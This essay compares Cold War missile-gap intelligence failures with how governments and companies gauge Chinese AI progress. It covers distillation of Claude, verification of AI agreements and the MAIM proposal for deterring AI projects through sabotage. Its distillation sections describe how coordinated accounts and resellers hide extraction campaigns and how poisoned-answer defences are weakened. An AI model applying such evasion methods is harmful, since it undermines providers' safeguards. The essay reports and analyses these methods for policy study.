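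Some Chinese models have identified themselves as Claude, which anyone can test. In *How distillation is used today*, Lambert attributes this to training on Claude's outputs. But a model could also learn to call itself Claude from Claude's answers on public websites, so this behavior doesn't prove a secret campaign to distill Claude.

The government's advisory lists GPT-5 among the models DeepSeek copied between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train V3 and R1. But V3 and R1 were both out by the end of January 2025, and OpenAI didn't release GPT-5 until August. Later updates to DeepSeek's models might explain some of the other models on the list, but not GPT-5, which DeepSeek could not have copied before its release. The agencies also state that Moonshot took significant data from Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3, but Lambert thinks Fable 5 came out too late to have had an effect. These timing problems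 don't undermine Anthropic's records, but they are a reason for caution about the advisory's claims regarding particular models.

### Company records as intelligence

A rival that distills a model sends evidence of its work to the company it is copying, whereas during the Cold War the United States had to place sensors or agents where they could pick up signs of Soviet work. The company can read the rival's prompts, which may show what the rival wants its next model to do. These prompts can therefore be as revealing as the Soviet purity requirements for calcium, which pointed to a reactor.

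DeepSeek asked Claude to grade answers against set criteria and to rewrite politically sensitive questions so they would pass Chinese censorship. Moonshot concentrated on coding, data analysis and software that operates a computer. Before Z.ai released GLM-5.3, Anthropic identified a campaign in which Z.ai's researchers built hacking puzzles from public lists of software flaws. They collected solutions from another American company's best model and used Claude mainly to grade them. The records had indicated a focus on hacking, and Z.ai later reported a large improvement in that area.

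This evidence can also provide warning before a model is released, unlike tests of the finished model. Anthropic detected MiniMax's campaign before MiniMax released the model it was training. When Anthropic released a new Claude model, MiniMax redirected nearly half of its traffic to the new model within 24 hours.

The forwarded customer requests also gave Anthropic, a private company, information unrelated to distillation that a spy agency would normally have to steal. One user, whom Anthropic considers probably linked to the Chinese military, submitted surveillance records of one person's movements, apparently believing that a Chinese model would analyze them. Other requests contained working passwords for a Russian government database.

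Individual accounts may not look suspicious. The 28.8 million exchanges in the June letter averaged about 26 a day for each of the 25,000 accounts over 45 days, and an office worker could send that many. Even at Alibaba's peak of nearly 3 million a day from about 3,500 accounts, each account averaged roughly 860, which an automated coding tool might produce. Anthropic looks instead for near-identical prompts that arrive tens of thousands of times from hundreds of coordinated accounts. Resellers make this pattern harder to detect by mixing those prompts with ordinary customers' requests, and one network ran more than 20,000 accounts at once.

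A rival can avoid leaving such records by buying saved conversations, as SenseTime did, or by distilling an open-weight model on its own computers. Lambert notes that the strongest model is often not the best teacher, so an open one may work well. Finding no sign of distillation in a company's records is therefore weak evidence that a competitor has stopped.

Companies also have to choose between watching a campaign and stopping it. Banning accounts prevents the company from learning more from them and encourages the rival to hide better. After Anthropic banned one group of Alibaba's accounts, Alibaba quickly moved to a second. The NSA, CISA and FBI recommend subtly altering the answers given to suspected distillers to make them less useful for training, much as British and American officers once planned to contaminate Soviet calcium with boron. But Allouah and colleagues found that, against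 the best such defenses, student models trained with more weight on the most useful answers scored roughly 50% higher than those trained with equal weight on all answers.

### Atomic espionage and what remains to be built

The Soviet Union also copied from a more advanced rival. Klaus Fuchs, a German-born physicist who worked on the American bomb at Los Alamos, gave the Soviets the design of the plutonium bomb, and they followed it closely in their first bomb. Historians often estimate that espionage saved the Soviet program a year or two. But the Soviet Union still had to make its own plutonium, which meant finding uranium, buying calcium, building a reactor beside a lake and running it for months. Each of these steps left traces.

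Distillation can save more of the work, because the teacher's answers carry over some of the ability that its developer paid to create. Training on those answers also takes little computing power. Epoch AI estimates that R1 can be distilled with about 4 billion tokens. By the 6ND formula, one pass through them with a 32-billion-parameter student takes

6 × (32 × 10⁹) × (4 × 10⁹) ≈ 7.7 × 10²⁰ FLOP

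A single server with eight H100s could train the student in under three days at 40% of their peak rate. Nobody could identify the server from satellite images or power readings. But the student has to start from a capable base model that someone has already trained. A small developer can download one, while a company that wants to approach the frontier probably has to train its own.

Suppose MiniMax obtained 100 billion tokens from Claude, which Epoch AI considers possible, and used them to train a model as large as DeepSeek's V3. The training would take about 2.2 × 10²² FLOP, less than 1% of the computation in V3's initial training. The developer would also need computing power for experiments, further training and serving customers, some of which it could rent abroad.

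The developer would also still have to do much of the engineering. Lambert describes a first training set of about a million prompts with good answers as only the beginning. The developer then has to generate and filter more data and do extensive reinforcement learning. That training requires practice tasks and software that checks the results, though Alibaba used Claude to help develop those as well.

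Epoch AI guesses that distillation could reduce the computation needed for broadly similar capabilities several-fold, but probably not tenfold. If a model that would otherwise take 10²⁶ FLOP needed a third as much, 10,000 H100s could train it in about 96 days while drawing 10 megawatts. A site that size is roughly the smallest that satellites can reliably recognize as a data center. With a tenfold reduction, 3,000 H100s could train it in the same time on 3 megawatts, and the site would be much easier to miss.

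### How much of China's progress does it explain?

The Chinese companies kept finding new ways to get access after bans, which suggests that they value distillation. Anthropic believes MiniMax set up its own reselling service through a shell company to collect conversations. Anthropic's internal research found that fewer exchanges than these companies had collected could produce significant gains in coding, reasoning and the use of software tools. Jamestown Foundation's *Chinese Research Details Distillation for Military Use* finds that published Chinese research documents a deliberate effort to distill frontier reasoning, although such papers can't show how much any commercial model gained.

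Wildeford argues in *China Is Reverse-Engineering America's Best AI Models* that the benefit of distillation accumulates, because a better model gives its developer a better starting point for the next one.

One reason to doubt that distillation has a large effect is that much work remains after copying. Lambert thinks distillation is becoming less important as developers do more reinforcement learning. Beren (2026), in *Distillation Ain't What It Used To Be*, accepts that data from frontier models helps a student begin to reason but considers it far from the main driver of Chinese progress. A student can also outperform its teacher in some areas, which imitation alone cannot explain. Lebovic (2026), in *Chinese models are sometimes better, even if they're distilled*, gives the hacking ability of Z.ai's GLM-5.1 as an example.

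The timing also fits poorly with the American agencies' strongest claim, that distillation is the core of Chinese development. On Epoch AI's capabilities index, as cited by SCSP, the gap between the best American and Chinese models shrank from about 26 points in September 2023 to about 3 in January 2025. The agencies date the campaigns only to "at least late 2024," after most of that narrowing had happened. The gap then grew to about 9 points by November 2025, while distillation was under way. However, earlier copying may have gone undetected, and the gap might have grown more without distillation.

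Another possible sign of copying is a high share of research computing devoted to final training runs, because a developer that learns mainly from others should need fewer experiments of its own. Epoch AI found that this share was relatively high at MiniMax but not at Z.ai, and it considers the evidence inconclusive.

Cutting off access would more directly test whether distillation is the core of Chinese AI development. If it were, the setback should be lasting, and the lag behind American models should keep growing for as long as the restrictions held. Interconnected's *Why Do Some Chinese AI Labs Distill* predicts only a temporary setback, worst for independent developers and milder for large technology companies with plenty of their own data.

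## The missile gap and how governments judge hidden rivals

In August 1957, the Soviet Union tested the world's first ICBM, and in October it launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite. That December, American intelligence agencies estimated that the Soviets could have 500 ICBMs ready for use as early as mid-1960. In mid-1961, the Soviets had four launchers. Americans called the supposed Soviet lead the missile gap, and the agencies took almost four years to establish that the United States was ahead.

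### From bombers to missiles

The agencies had recently made a similar mistake about bombers. At a Moscow air show in July 1955, American attachés counted 28 Bisons, a new long-range bomber. Air Force intelligence assumed that the Soviet Union had built about twice that many. It also estimated production from the size of the Moscow factory, which analysts worked out from German aerial photographs from the Second World War. In 1956, the agencies predicted in a joint National Intelligence Estimate that the Soviet Union would have 500 long-range bombers within four or five years.

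Bird and Bird, in *Penetrating the Iron Curtain*, a CIA collection on the missile gap, reprint an account by the journalist Fred Kaplan of how CIA economists found the error. The Air Force thought the factory made Bisons in batches of ten. But in photographs, the tail numbers ended only in the digits 0 to 4, which suggested batches of five. If all ten digits were equally common, the chance that n photographed planes would all end in 0 to 4 would be about

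(1/2)ⁿ

or 3% for five planes and 0.1% for ten. The Air Force replied that the sample was too small to prove anything.

After Sputnik, U.S. intelligence agencies dropped their high forecast for Soviet bombers but still assumed that Soviet leaders wanted a force large enough to destroy American bases and cities. According to Fred Kaplan, the Air Force essentially replaced "bombers" with "ICBMs" in its forecast and kept the number 500. The United States itself planned to have only 24 Atlas ICBMs by 1960 and 65 by 1961.

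### Many estimates, few missiles

American analysts had good evidence about Soviet missile tests from radar and telemetry. By the summer of 1958, they had counted only six ICBM tests. Convair, which made the Atlas, believed a missile needed at least 20 tests before it was ready for use. A panel of outside experts expected 20 to 30 more Soviet tests between November 1958 and July 1959. When the panel met again in August 1959, there had been only 15, so it concluded that the Soviet program was moving at a deliberate pace.

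Analysts had almost no evidence of deployment. By April 1960, an interagency group had examined about 95 suspected launch locations and could confirm only the test range. Every agency still forecast a substantial force. The table gives their forecasts for mid-1963, when the Soviet Union had 91 launchers. Some figures count missiles and others count launchers.

| Date of estimate | CIA or majority view | Air Force | Army and Navy |
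|---|---|---|---|
| February 1960 | 350 to 450 | 640 | 200 |
| August 1960 | 400 | 700 | 200 |
| June 1961 | 150 to 300 | 550 | 100 to 200 |

In February 1960, a majority of the US intelligence agencies forecast that the Soviet Union would have 140 to 200 ICBM launchers by mid-1961, at least 35 times the true number. The agencies disagreed, but they all assumed that the Soviet Union would widely deploy its first ICBM, the SS-6. The missile worked well in tests and as a space rocket, but it was a cumbersome weapon because it needed enormous support facilities and its extremely cold propellant could not stay in the tanks for long. CIA's *History of the 'Missile Gap'* (1970), an internal review from 1968, reports that analysts later concluded the Soviet Union had decided in 1958 to deploy only a few SS-6s and wait for better missiles.

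Sherman Kent, who headed the office that drafted the estimates, admitted in an unpublished note of February 1961 that the evidence on deployment was too poor to support numbers. But the threat seemed so serious, he wrote, that "we do not have the option whether or not to talk in numbers."

### Who gained from high estimates

A large Soviet missile force would justify a large American one, and so more money for the Air Force and missile manufacturers. In 1958, Thomas Lanphier, a Convair executive, told Senator Stuart Symington that the CIA was undercounting Soviet tests. Symington, a Democrat preparing to run for president, took the claim to the CIA's director, Allen Dulles, and then to President Eisenhower. A committee under an Air Force colonel investigated and found nothing to support it. Lanphier's sources may have counted tests of shorter-range missiles as ICBM tests.

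Khrushchev gained from the high estimates too. In February 1959, he announced that the Soviet Union had organized mass production of ICBMs. CIA analysts accepted this as fact that June in an assessment of Soviet statements.

The Army and Navy competed with the Air Force for money, so they benefited from low estimates of Soviet missiles. Other agencies dismissed the two services' estimates partly for that reason, but those estimates were the closest to the truth. The other agencies did have some reason for doubt, because the head of naval intelligence had refused for years to believe that the Soviet Union had exploded an atomic bomb.

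People outside the government often didn't know that the agencies disagreed. The RAND Corporation, a research institute that worked mainly for the Air Force, received only the Air Force's figures after 1958. To be careful, its analysts checked whether their conclusions would hold if the Soviet Union attacked with 150 or 250 missiles instead of 500. They had no reason to try 50, because they didn't know that some agencies were forecasting so few.

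Eisenhower asked an aide, Andrew Goodpaster, to find out what had happened to the bomber gap. Goodpaster traced it to a series of false assumptions about production, which made Eisenhower more skeptical of the missile gap. But he couldn't explain his reasons to Symington, because some of his evidence came from U-2 spy planes, whose flights were secret even from Congress.

### How photographs and a spy closed the gap

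The U-2s had photographed the Soviet missile test centers but not most of the areas where the Soviet Union might base ICBMs. Eisenhower stopped the flights for 16 months at the height of the controversy, partly because of Soviet protests. In May 1960, Soviet air defenses shot down a U-2 that was due to photograph several suspected bases, and the flights over the Soviet Union ended.

That August, the United States recovered film from a Corona reconnaissance satellite for the first time. The satellite had taken more usable photographs of the Soviet Union than all 24 U-2 flights combined. Its photographs showed less detail than those from the U-2, but satellites could cover far more territory.

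A disaster gave analysts evidence that the Soviet Union was developing a replacement for the SS-6, which made a large SS-6 force less likely. On 25 October 1960, Moscow radio reported that the commander of the Soviet missile forces had died in an air crash. Analysts noticed many flights to the test range that day, followed by three months without a launch. They later learned that a new type of ICBM had exploded on the ground and killed or injured hundreds of people.

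In the spring of 1961, Oleg Penkovskiy, a colonel in Soviet military intelligence who was spying for the CIA and the British, told them that Khrushchev was bluffing and had hardly any ICBMs. His word alone was not enough, but better satellite photographs soon supported it by showing that suspected bases were either not missile sites or still in early construction. In September, US intelligence agencies cut their estimate of Soviet ICBM launchers to between 10 and 25.

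Even the estimate of no more than 25 launchers was too high. But the expert panel judged that the Soviet Union could not carry out an effective first strike with so few, so the remaining error hardly mattered for the main decision.

### Does thin evidence still produce high estimates?

American analysts failed to foresee practically every important Soviet missile breakthrough in this period, including Sputnik, according to David (2020), which draws on declassified records. After these failures, they probably worried more about underestimating the Soviet Union again than about overestimating it.

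Estimates of foreign AI have been wrong in both directions. DeepSeek's success surprised many people who thought China was further behind, while public estimates of the computation used to train Claude models were typically too high. Estimates of Huawei's output in 2026 differ by a factor of at least two. The agencies disagreed by more than that in 1960, but the missile gap shows that the true figure can fall outside the whole range of estimates. For example, an unknown factory making memory chips could put Huawei's output above every published estimate.

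Analysts know more about China's aims in AI than they knew about Soviet plans for the SS-6. In *AGI Has Quietly Become Central to Beijing's AI Strategy*, Johnson (2025) writes that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people, is a top priority for Chinese technology planners. CSET's *Wuhan's AI Development* cites an assessment of Chinese scientific papers that supports China's public claim to be working toward AGI. But goals are weak evidence of progress, and in the 1950s analysts relied too heavily on what Soviet leaders wanted when estimating how many missiles they would have.

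Companies on both sides also have interests at stake. Anthropic benefits when officials regard Chinese competitors as a serious threat, while Nvidia wants to sell more chips. As with the Army and Navy in 1960, these interests are a reason to check the companies' claims but don't make them false.

In November 2026, news reports alleged that a suspected Chinese intelligence operative had targeted Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang. China denied this. Nvidia's board ordered an independent investigation and said it had no reason to believe that company secrets had leaked. *Espionage, AI, and the Risks of Strategic Overreaction*, by Hannas and Chang of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), warns that an attempt to spy is not proof of stolen technology. It also warns against dismissing an allegation because it is politically inconvenient or accepting it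 because it supports a preferred policy.

### Missing evidence and Beijing Military City

During the missile gap, American estimators decided that a lack of evidence for deployed Soviet missiles did not show that there were none. The Air Force went further and argued that the Soviet Union was probably hiding its missiles. Officers in the Strategic Air Command, which operated the American bombers, gave briefings about ICBMs concealed in barns and medieval monasteries.

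Whether missing evidence means anything depends on how much an observer should have found. If photographs cover a share c of the possible territory, and n missile bases are scattered at random, the chance that the photographs miss every base is

(1 − c)ⁿ

If bases were scattered at random, an observer with 20% coverage would have an 80% chance of missing a single base but only about a 1% chance of missing all of 20. The Soviet Union could have put its bases where the U-2s had not flown, but a force of 500 missiles would still have been very hard to miss. Roland Inlow, a CIA missile analyst, estimated that building it would have taken hundreds of thousands of workers and many factories, so there should have been other signs even where there were no photographs.

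A secret AI project might need only one site, so failing to find it is weaker evidence that it doesn't exist than it would be for a project spread over many sites. In *Beijing Military City may be top cover for a covert AGI program*, Webster proposes a possible location, a high-security complex under construction in southwest Beijing. The complex covers about 1,500 acres, roughly ten times the area of the Pentagon, and shows signs of underground construction. Webster argues that its military purpose would explain the heavy security and that a nearby lake could cool a data center and partly hide its heat.

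Webster acknowledges that there is no public evidence of large-scale AI computing at the complex, but adds that China would try to conceal any evidence of a secret program. That is true, but it means the lack of evidence can't count against the theory. The complex's size and security don't support it either, because a military command center would have both. The essay shows only that the location would be suitable for such a program.

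Heat-sensing satellites could easily detect a 500-megawatt data center that released all its heat into a lake with an area of one square kilometer. The lake would receive 500 watts per square meter. A lake surface typically loses an extra 20 to 50 watts per square meter for each degree it warms, so the water would warm by roughly 10 to 25°C. A site of that size would also need large power lines or its own power station.

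Chip counts are less useful here because a project with 100,000 H100-equivalents would use only 4% to 7% of the 1.4 to 2.7 million that China may have had at the end of 2025. The uncertainty about the number of smuggled chips alone is more than ten times the size of such a project. An analyst should therefore treat a secret program in Beijing as possible but unsupported by evidence, and look for power lines and heat before more signs of secrecy.

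### Monitoring is also spying

The Corona photographs showed how few missiles the Soviet Union had, but they also showed American planners where to aim. Coe and Vaynman, two political scientists whose work Daley summarizes, consider this a main reason arms control is rare. A state needs to see enough of its rival's forces to know whether the rival is keeping an agreement, but what it sees may help it in a war.

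Suppose that a is the least access that would satisfy the state doing the checking, and s is the most that the other state can safely allow. They can agree only if

a ≤ s

Better analysis lets the checking state learn more from the same data, so it needs less data to verify an agreement. The same data also reveal more of the other state's secrets, so that state can safely share less. If the amount it can safely share falls faster than the amount the checking state needs, better technology makes agreement harder.

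Daley expects this problem to be serious for AI. A data center might report only how much its chips were used. But the other side could combine a long series of these reports with satellite images, job postings and data on chip shipments to learn how often a company runs experiments and how reliable a country's computing supply is. It could also store the reports and analyze them years later with better AI.

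Daley's remedy is "filterability," which means designing the monitoring so that the host can check what information the system collects and passes on. Researchers have measured and reduced such leaks in six limited verification tasks, but nobody has shown that filterability would work against a hostile state. It also wouldn't limit what a state can learn from its own satellites and spies.

### How much doubt is acceptable?

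Seismologists could not settle the early 1963 dispute over whether a test ban should allow three or seven inspections a year, because each number reflected a political judgment about how much doubt a government should accept. Daley draws on Nancy Gallagher's history of nuclear verification, which shows how politicians used such doubts. Both sides made technical arguments. Opponents of a complete test ban assumed that a cheat could easily muffle an explosion in a large cavity, while supporters emphasized how hard that would be and what would happen to a cheat who was caught.

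A limit on large AI training runs would similarly require governments to decide what chance of detecting a violation was good enough and how quickly they needed to detect it. An opponent of an agreement could cite every imaginable way of cheating as proof that nobody could verify the agreement.

Daley argues that these problems reinforce one another. Fear of spying leads a state to restrict access, which leaves more doubt about whether it is complying. Its rival's domestic critics then demand stricter checks, which increase the fear of spying.

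Daley suggests that the two sides test monitoring methods together before they negotiate. An international group of seismologists did this for nuclear tests, but the work took two decades, which would be far too slow for AI.

The missile gap shows that governments can sometimes accept very uncertain estimates. In September 1961, the estimate of 10 to 25 Soviet launchers was at least twice the four recorded that summer. It was still accurate enough, because a first strike would have taken many more than 25 missiles. With AI, no one knows how much computing power, or what level of capability, would give one country a decisive military advantage, so governments can't easily say how accurate their estimates have to be.

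### Evidence in private hands

In 1960, the American government held most of the evidence about Soviet missiles and decided who saw it. Agencies even withheld it from one another. The Air Force, for example, did not share its list of suspected launch sites until an interagency committee demanded it.

Private companies now sell satellite images to almost anyone. In an article for Good Authority, the political scientists Theo Milonopoulos and Erik Lin-Greenberg describe how researchers used commercial images in 2021 to find more than 100 suspected missile silos under construction in western China. The images came from Planet, which operated more than 200 satellites. US Strategic Command later all but confirmed the discovery. It had probably known about the silos already and could now discuss them without revealing its own sources.

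The paper points out that governments therefore have less control over when such discoveries become public, and that public discoveries can push leaders toward confrontation. They can also correct false claims. If journalists in 1960 had been able to buy images of Soviet missile sites, Eisenhower could have answered Symington without revealing the U-2. Images can also mislead. James Acton, a nuclear weapons expert, suggested that China might have dug extra silos as part of a shell game to hide how many missiles it had.

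Other evidence about AI is much harder for outsiders to check. Anthropic holds the records behind its accusations of distillation, and chipmakers hold the sales records. Much like the Air Force with its list of launch sites, these companies control the evidence and have an interest in the conclusion. An American agency may be able to demand records from an American company, but it can't demand them from a Chinese one.

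### What AI companies advertise

The United States built its first atomic bomb in secret. Los Alamos, where scientists designed it, did not appear on maps, and residents were barely allowed to communicate with the outside world. AI Frontiers' *Can the US Prevent AGI from Being Stolen?* (2025) contrasts this with today's leading American AI companies, which say publicly that they want to build AGI. They also announce new models and data centers to attract customers and investors.

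A program can be well publicized and still hard to judge. Khrushchev advertised Soviet missiles while hiding how few there were. AI companies also have reasons to exaggerate, but once a model is on sale, customers and testers can check the company's claims directly, which outsiders couldn't do with Soviet missiles. When the American center CAISI tested DeepSeek V4 Pro, for example, it found that the model was much further behind American models than DeepSeek's own results had suggested.

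This openness may not last. AI Frontiers describes the security that RAND researchers recommend for protecting a model from the most capable foreign spies. The few people with access to the complete model might have to work in sealed rooms, without phones, on computers cut off from the internet. If companies or governments adopted such measures, outsiders would lose much of the evidence they have now.

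### When progress outruns the estimate

American agencies had time to correct their mistake about missiles. Almost four years passed between the high estimate of December 1957 and the low one of September 1961, and the Soviet Union still had very few ICBMs. Launch sites take years to build and do not move, so a satellite that misses one this month may find it later.

A mistake about AI could become outdated much sooner. If algorithmic efficiency improves sixfold a year, the computation needed for a given result falls over 3.75 years by a factor of

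6^3.75 ≈ 830

Even a six-month delay would reduce it by a factor of about 2.4. The sixfold rate is uncertain, but an estimate based on a country's chip count can go out of date even if the count is correct. This matters most if a government plans to use such estimates to decide when to attack.

### Deterrence by sabotage

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) argue that rival states would sabotage any attempt to dominate the world with AI. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang founded the data company Scale AI. Their main concern is superintelligence, which they define as AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. A state that had it first might be able to disarm its rivals, so the rivals would try to stop it beforehand. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang call this standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM).

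The name MAIM recalls mutual assured destruction, in which each side avoids nuclear war because the other would retaliate. Under MAIM, a state would act before a rival finished its AI project. It might start with covert sabotage, move on to open cyberattacks and, as a last resort, physically attack data centers. *Superintelligence Strategy*, which proposes MAIM, describes the activity most worth deterring as "intelligence recursion," meaning AI research done entirely by AI systems. The threat alone is meant to persuade states not to begin.

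*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) considers such a standoff a possible default, since states have sabotaged rivals' weapons programs before, as the United States and Israel did with cyberattacks on Iran's nuclear program. But the standoff would be stable only if each side could see enough of the other's work and could disrupt it.

### Would they see it in time?

Jason Ross Arnold argues in AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) that governments probably would not be able to track a rival's AI progress reliably. Chips and data centers are the easiest to count, but a better algorithm might matter more, as DeepSeek's R1 suggested. Progress could also come too suddenly for spies to report it in time, and intelligence agencies would have to watch many companies at once. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that AI tools could help verify more dispersed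 development, but Arnold objects that those tools don't yet exist.

Spying could also make the rivalry worse. An agent who learns how close a rival is to superintelligence may also learn how to build it, and the rival can't tell which the agent wanted. A state might also spread false reports that its program was behind, to avoid sabotage. Khrushchev's deception had the opposite aim, to make the Soviet missile program look more advanced than it was.

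Arnold describes two possible errors. The United States might see China stockpiling chips for an ordinary cloud service and attack it as a superintelligence project. Or it might miss a real project until it was too late. A simple calculation shows why the first error would be hard to avoid. Let p be the probability that the rival's project is a real threat, L the loss from failing to stop a real one, and C the cost of attacking a harmless one. If a justified attack costs little by comparison, attacking looks better than waiting when

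p × L > (1 − p) × C

or

p > C / (C + L)

If leaving a real threat alone were nine times as harmful as attacking a harmless target, a government would attack whenever it thought the chance of a real threat was above 10%. Almost nine in ten targets just above that threshold would be harmless. The more dangerous superintelligence seems, the less evidence a government would demand before attacking.

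The mistaken belief in a missile gap led the United States to start or speed up about a dozen strategic weapons programs. This was expensive, but it did not lead to an attack on Soviet factories. If the United States had followed a policy like MAIM in 1958, it might have attacked a missile force that barely existed.

Other critics doubt that states could tell when to act. The Modern War Institute's *An Algorithmic Loosening of the Atomic Screw* questions the assumption that great powers would know when a rival was close to superintelligence. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Refining MAIM* calls the proposal's red lines unclear and impossible to monitor, and questions whether sabotage could reliably stop a project.

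In the RAND commentary *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) examine whether the threat of sabotage would deter anyone. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, quote their argument that a state would lose about as much by halting its own program as it would if a rival sabotaged it. The state might therefore decide to continue and risk sabotage. Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr also warn that poor intelligence could lead to premature attacks.

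### The defense of the proposal

Hendrycks and Khoja reply that poor intelligence and sudden breakthroughs would make a race to superintelligence dangerous with or without their proposal. They argue that states would consider sabotage anyway, so it would be safer to discuss in advance what would provoke it. Smaller acts of sabotage could also warn a rival before a larger attack. A rival that pressed on would have to spend heavily on protecting its data centers, leaving less money for research.

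Hendrycks and Khoja also reject the claim that deterrence needs precise red lines. The United States has never specified exactly which cyberattack on its power grid would bring a nuclear response, and no rival has tested the limit. David Abecassis, another critic, argues that AI research without human help could lead to superintelligence within days or weeks, leaving no time to respond. They answer that most forecasts put that timeline at months to years.

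Their first reply is partly persuasive, because a government that feared superintelligence might sabotage a rival even if nobody had proposed MAIM. But a public policy of sabotage could still prepare officials to carry out an attack, which would make an attack based on mistaken evidence more likely. The comparison with the power grid is also weaker than it looks, because a government knows when its own grid has failed but would have to infer from outside what a rival's computers were doing.

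Intelligence recursion would be especially hard to observe. It would happen inside data centers that already train models and serve customers, so satellite images would look much the same before and after it began. Even METR, which had Anthropic's cooperation, could publish only part of what it learned about the company's research. A hostile government would need spies in the company or access to its computers to detect it. Hendrycks and Khoja consider this kind of spying realistic because security at most AI companies is lax.

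Better security could prevent theft, but it would also make sabotage harder. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) warns that if projects became highly resistant to cyberattacks and other sabotage, only the threat of missile strikes would remain, which would be dangerously unstable.

Critics also disagree with Hendrycks and Khoja about how much a lead would be worth. Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney, who study AI policy, note that the United States and China are probably only months apart, and doubt that either could gain a decisive advantage. Hendrycks and Khoja think recursion could turn a small lead into an overwhelming one. The answer determines how large L is in the calculation above, but no one can yet settle the question from evidence.

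### Making a surprise less dangerous

Other RAND researchers have proposed policies that depend less on seeing what a rival is doing. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) suggest making the American AI industry more resilient, drawing on developments that stabilized the Cold War nuclear rivalry. Mazarr's *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* recommends mutual restraint and reassurance as well as resilience.

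The missile gap became less dangerous in a similar way. In the late 1950s, the United States feared for its bombers because they sat on a few unprotected bases. By the early 1960s, it was putting missiles on submarines and in hardened silos, where they were much harder to destroy. Misjudging the Soviet arsenal by a hundred missiles then mattered less. It isn't clear what the equivalent would be for AI. A country could protect its data centers and power grid, but it might be unable to defend against weapons that only a superintelligence could design.

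### What American agencies are told to collect

DeepSeek's success raised doubts about how well American intelligence was following Chinese AI. Arnold quotes an article in *The Cipher Brief*, a security publication, which inferred from senior officials' surprise that the intelligence agencies had given no warning. Their surprise is indirect evidence, since officials may overlook or forget a warning, and the agencies' reports are secret.

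The public instructions to American intelligence agencies on AI are brief. In October 2024, President Biden ordered a review of intelligence priorities to improve how agencies identified foreign spying and other intelligence threats to the American AI industry. The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 called on the agencies to prioritize, collect and share intelligence on foreign frontier AI projects that might affect national security. They were to work with the Department of Energy, the White House and CAISI, the center that tests Chinese models.

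The plan also called for regular comparisons of how far American and foreign militaries and intelligence services had adopted AI. These comparisons could improve on estimates based on chips or benchmark scores, because a country with a slightly weaker model might use it more effectively. The public plan doesn't specify which signs of a foreign project the agencies should look for, or how confident they must be before raising an alarm.
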